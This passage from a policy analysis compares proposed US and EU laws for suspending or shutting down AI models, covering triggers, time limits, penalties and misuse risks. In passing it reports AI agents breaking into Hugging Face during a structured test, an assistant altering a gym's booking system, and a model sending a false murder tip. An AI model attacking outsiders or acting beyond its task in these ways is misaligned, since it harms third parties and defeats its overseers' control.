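A more serious problem is that the bill might not cover that incident. Its definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The models in Irregular's exercises and at the UK AI Security Institute were also taking structured tests. A court might decide that agents had left the test once they attacked outsiders, but nobody should have to settle that question during an emergency. Congress could limit the exclusion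 to actions that stay inside the test environment.

The definition is also very broad in places. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if this causes little or no harm. Read literally, this could include the Australian assistant that altered a gym's booking system, if it ran on a covered model. The bill requires the government's response to be proportionate, so a minor incident should not lead to a national shutdown, but much would still depend on one department's judgement.

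### Acting before the harm

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. As introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. The main thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

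The order could cover development and internal use as well as public access. This matters because the Hugging Face break-in involved a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users or purposes, so a company could keep a hospital service running while stopping an unsafe experiment. By default, the order would extend to modified versions of the model.

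The first order would be provisional and could last up to 45 days. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could then ask for a hearing, in which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

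| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency and consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| **Trigger** | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
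| **Public service** | Yes | Yes |
| **Internal use** | Possibly, if the company also sells covered models; the wording is unclear | Yes |
| **Training** | No express power | Yes, as part of development |
| **Time limit** | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
| **Challenge** | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours; petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing on a provisional order; court review of a final order |
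| **Maximum penalty for defying an order** | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act's time limits are an important protection, but court review could come late. Apart from constitutional claims, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could end before an ordinary court challenge began. The Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court sooner, but it sets no end date for the order.

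The original FRONTIER Act would also bar any official, including the President, from limiting a leading model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the process in section 8. A company could ask a court to block an order issued outside that process. This might prevent a repeat of June, although a government could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as protecting national security from foreign users. This restriction would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act unless Congress added a reference to section 8 to that bill.

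A $20 million daily fine would ruin a company earning $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford the fine for a long time. The threat of prison for executives who wilfully defy an order may therefore deter the largest companies more than fines would.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her November outline would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. The original would have overridden state rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision keeps a government power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the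 new version.

### Refusing permission in advance

A government can avoid some emergency shutdowns by refusing to let unsafe models go on sale. Refusing permission does less collateral damage than a later recall because nobody depends on a product that has never been sold.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would assess the model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block its release. This would give companies a clearer process than they had in June, but approval before public release comes too late to prevent an accident during training or testing.

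The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and public release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

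Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. This sequence makes sense, since a regulator can write a short-term stop order before it finishes designing a full testing programme. But without evaluators and agreed tests, officials would have to rely heavily on the company's own account of the danger, so the early emergency power would need strict time limits.

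### California and Europe

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took an enormous amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the model and any copies under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

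Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, even though a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be more dangerous than a large one doing basic work. The same objection applies to the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the false murder tip in Philadelphia. But the most serious incidents of 2026 involved much more capable models, so cost is a crude but useful starting point. The Kill Switch Act would let officials update its definitions every year to account for models' capabilities and uses.

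The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for how a system is used and how powerful its underlying model is. For high-risk uses, such as some in hiring or critical infrastructure, the people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Organisations using such a system must also suspend it if they have reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk.

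The Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, although the Act does not expressly require these models to have a stop button.

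The European approach usefully prevents a hospital or power company from leaving every decision to a distant AI developer. But it largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, when most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened.

### Why leave the decision to a company?

Companies usually know most about their own models and can act faster than a government department. The AI Emergency Button Act, another US proposal, would leave control of shutdowns with the companies. This avoids giving officials a new power over them, but it doesn't help if a company decides to keep a dangerous system running.

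A company may keep running an AI system that it should pause, because other people would bear much of the harm. Suppose a pause would cost the company $50 million, and continuing carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. If the company expects to pay only $1 billion of that, its expected loss from continuing is $10 million, which is less than the cost of pausing. But the expected loss to everybody is $100 million, so the company should pause. This difference is a good reason for somebody outside the company to have a say in the decision.

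The SAFE AI Act is also meant to narrow the gap by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the company in the example had to pay all $10 billion, it would have a financial reason to pause. But if it went bankrupt after paying $3 billion, its expected loss would be only $30 million, and it might still continue. Liability therefore works better for harms a company can afford to repay than for a catastrophe.

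President Trump opposes new regulation of this kind. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and questioning why an industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. His suspicion has some basis, because large companies sometimes support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. But the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold reduces this risk by exempting most small companies.

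Trump prefers to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal checks, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force. Voluntary standards can change faster than laws, and audits may find problems before anyone has to stop a model. But under voluntary standards, the company still decides what to do when it disagrees with its auditor.

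Trump's position is also hard to reconcile with his administration's order in June. Ten days earlier, he had signed an executive order that asked developers for up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models but expressly avoided creating a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later actions still amounted to unofficial licensing. The government can stop models without a shutdown law, but officials may then use other powers that have fewer rules about when and how to do so.

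### Misuse, forgery and sudden loss

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government order could quickly resolve a cyber intrusion. He tells Reason that the power to issue such orders is more likely to be misused or to create new problems. He also fears that companies would do only the minimum the law required instead of competing to be safer.

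His doubts about speed are well founded. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company, not the government, would carry out a shutdown order on the company's own machines, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company could not recall downloaded copies, and a customer's agent might switch to another model. A government order is therefore a poor first response to a fast-moving attack. It is more useful when a company refuses to stop, wants to restart too soon or has not noticed that its model is causing harm elsewhere.

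A shutdown switch could create a false sense of safety, so companies should test it rather than go without one. A regulator could require shutdown drills and publish the results. Companies could still compete by doing better than the legal minimum.

Political misuse is the most serious objection to government control. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the government could use its influence over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Given this history, a company might reasonably suspect that the June order was retaliation, though the history doesn't prove it.

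A shutdown law can reduce that danger by requiring officials to give written reasons and evidence, and by making orders expire. The FRONTIER Act does much of this, but a court should also be able to suspend a poorly supported provisional order within days. The judge could see secret evidence in private. Requiring a second department to agree before an order lasts more than a few days would add another check without delaying the initial shutdown.

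Someone outside the government might also try to misuse the power by forging an official order to make a company shut down a rival's service or a system that hospitals need. Companies therefore need a secure way to confirm that an order is genuine, just as agents need a way to recognise a genuine stop request. Keeping the controls with each company at least avoids the single point of failure that NVIDIA warned about in chips.

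Even a genuine shutdown order can hurt people who depend on the model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable with almost no warning. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should move users to a backup or an earlier model. Such a move is technically possible in some cases. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic already sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. A hospital would still need to know beforehand that the older model could do the job safely.

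Companies should have the duty to stop first, and the government should have a limited power to overrule them. Either should be able to order a short pause on incomplete evidence. The longer the pause lasts, or the more people it affects, the more evidence the government should have to produce.

### What is already law

Most of the powers in this debate exist only in proposals. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

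| Measure | What it requires or permits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Government can restrict foreigners' access to controlled technology | In force; the June order ended on 30 June |
| EU rules for the most powerful models | Security and incident reports; the Commission can require withdrawal | Duties in force since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
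| EU rules for high-risk systems | A way to stop the system safely | Enacted; originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no shutdown duty | In force since January 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal checks and outside audits | Voluntary; signed in September |
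| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty to keep a shutdown capability; emergency orders | Introduced in July; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Introduced in July and revised in November; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and emergency halting orders | Discussion draft |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Leaves the switch with companies | Proposed; not law |
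| California's SB 1047 | Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Vetoed in 2024 |

The federal bills have little time left in the current Congress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

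The election improved the prospects for regulation but did not remove the President's veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' incoming majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with all Democrats in favor, a bill would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind or enough Republicans join the Democrats, the next federal order to stop a model will probably rest on a law written for something else, as the order in June did.
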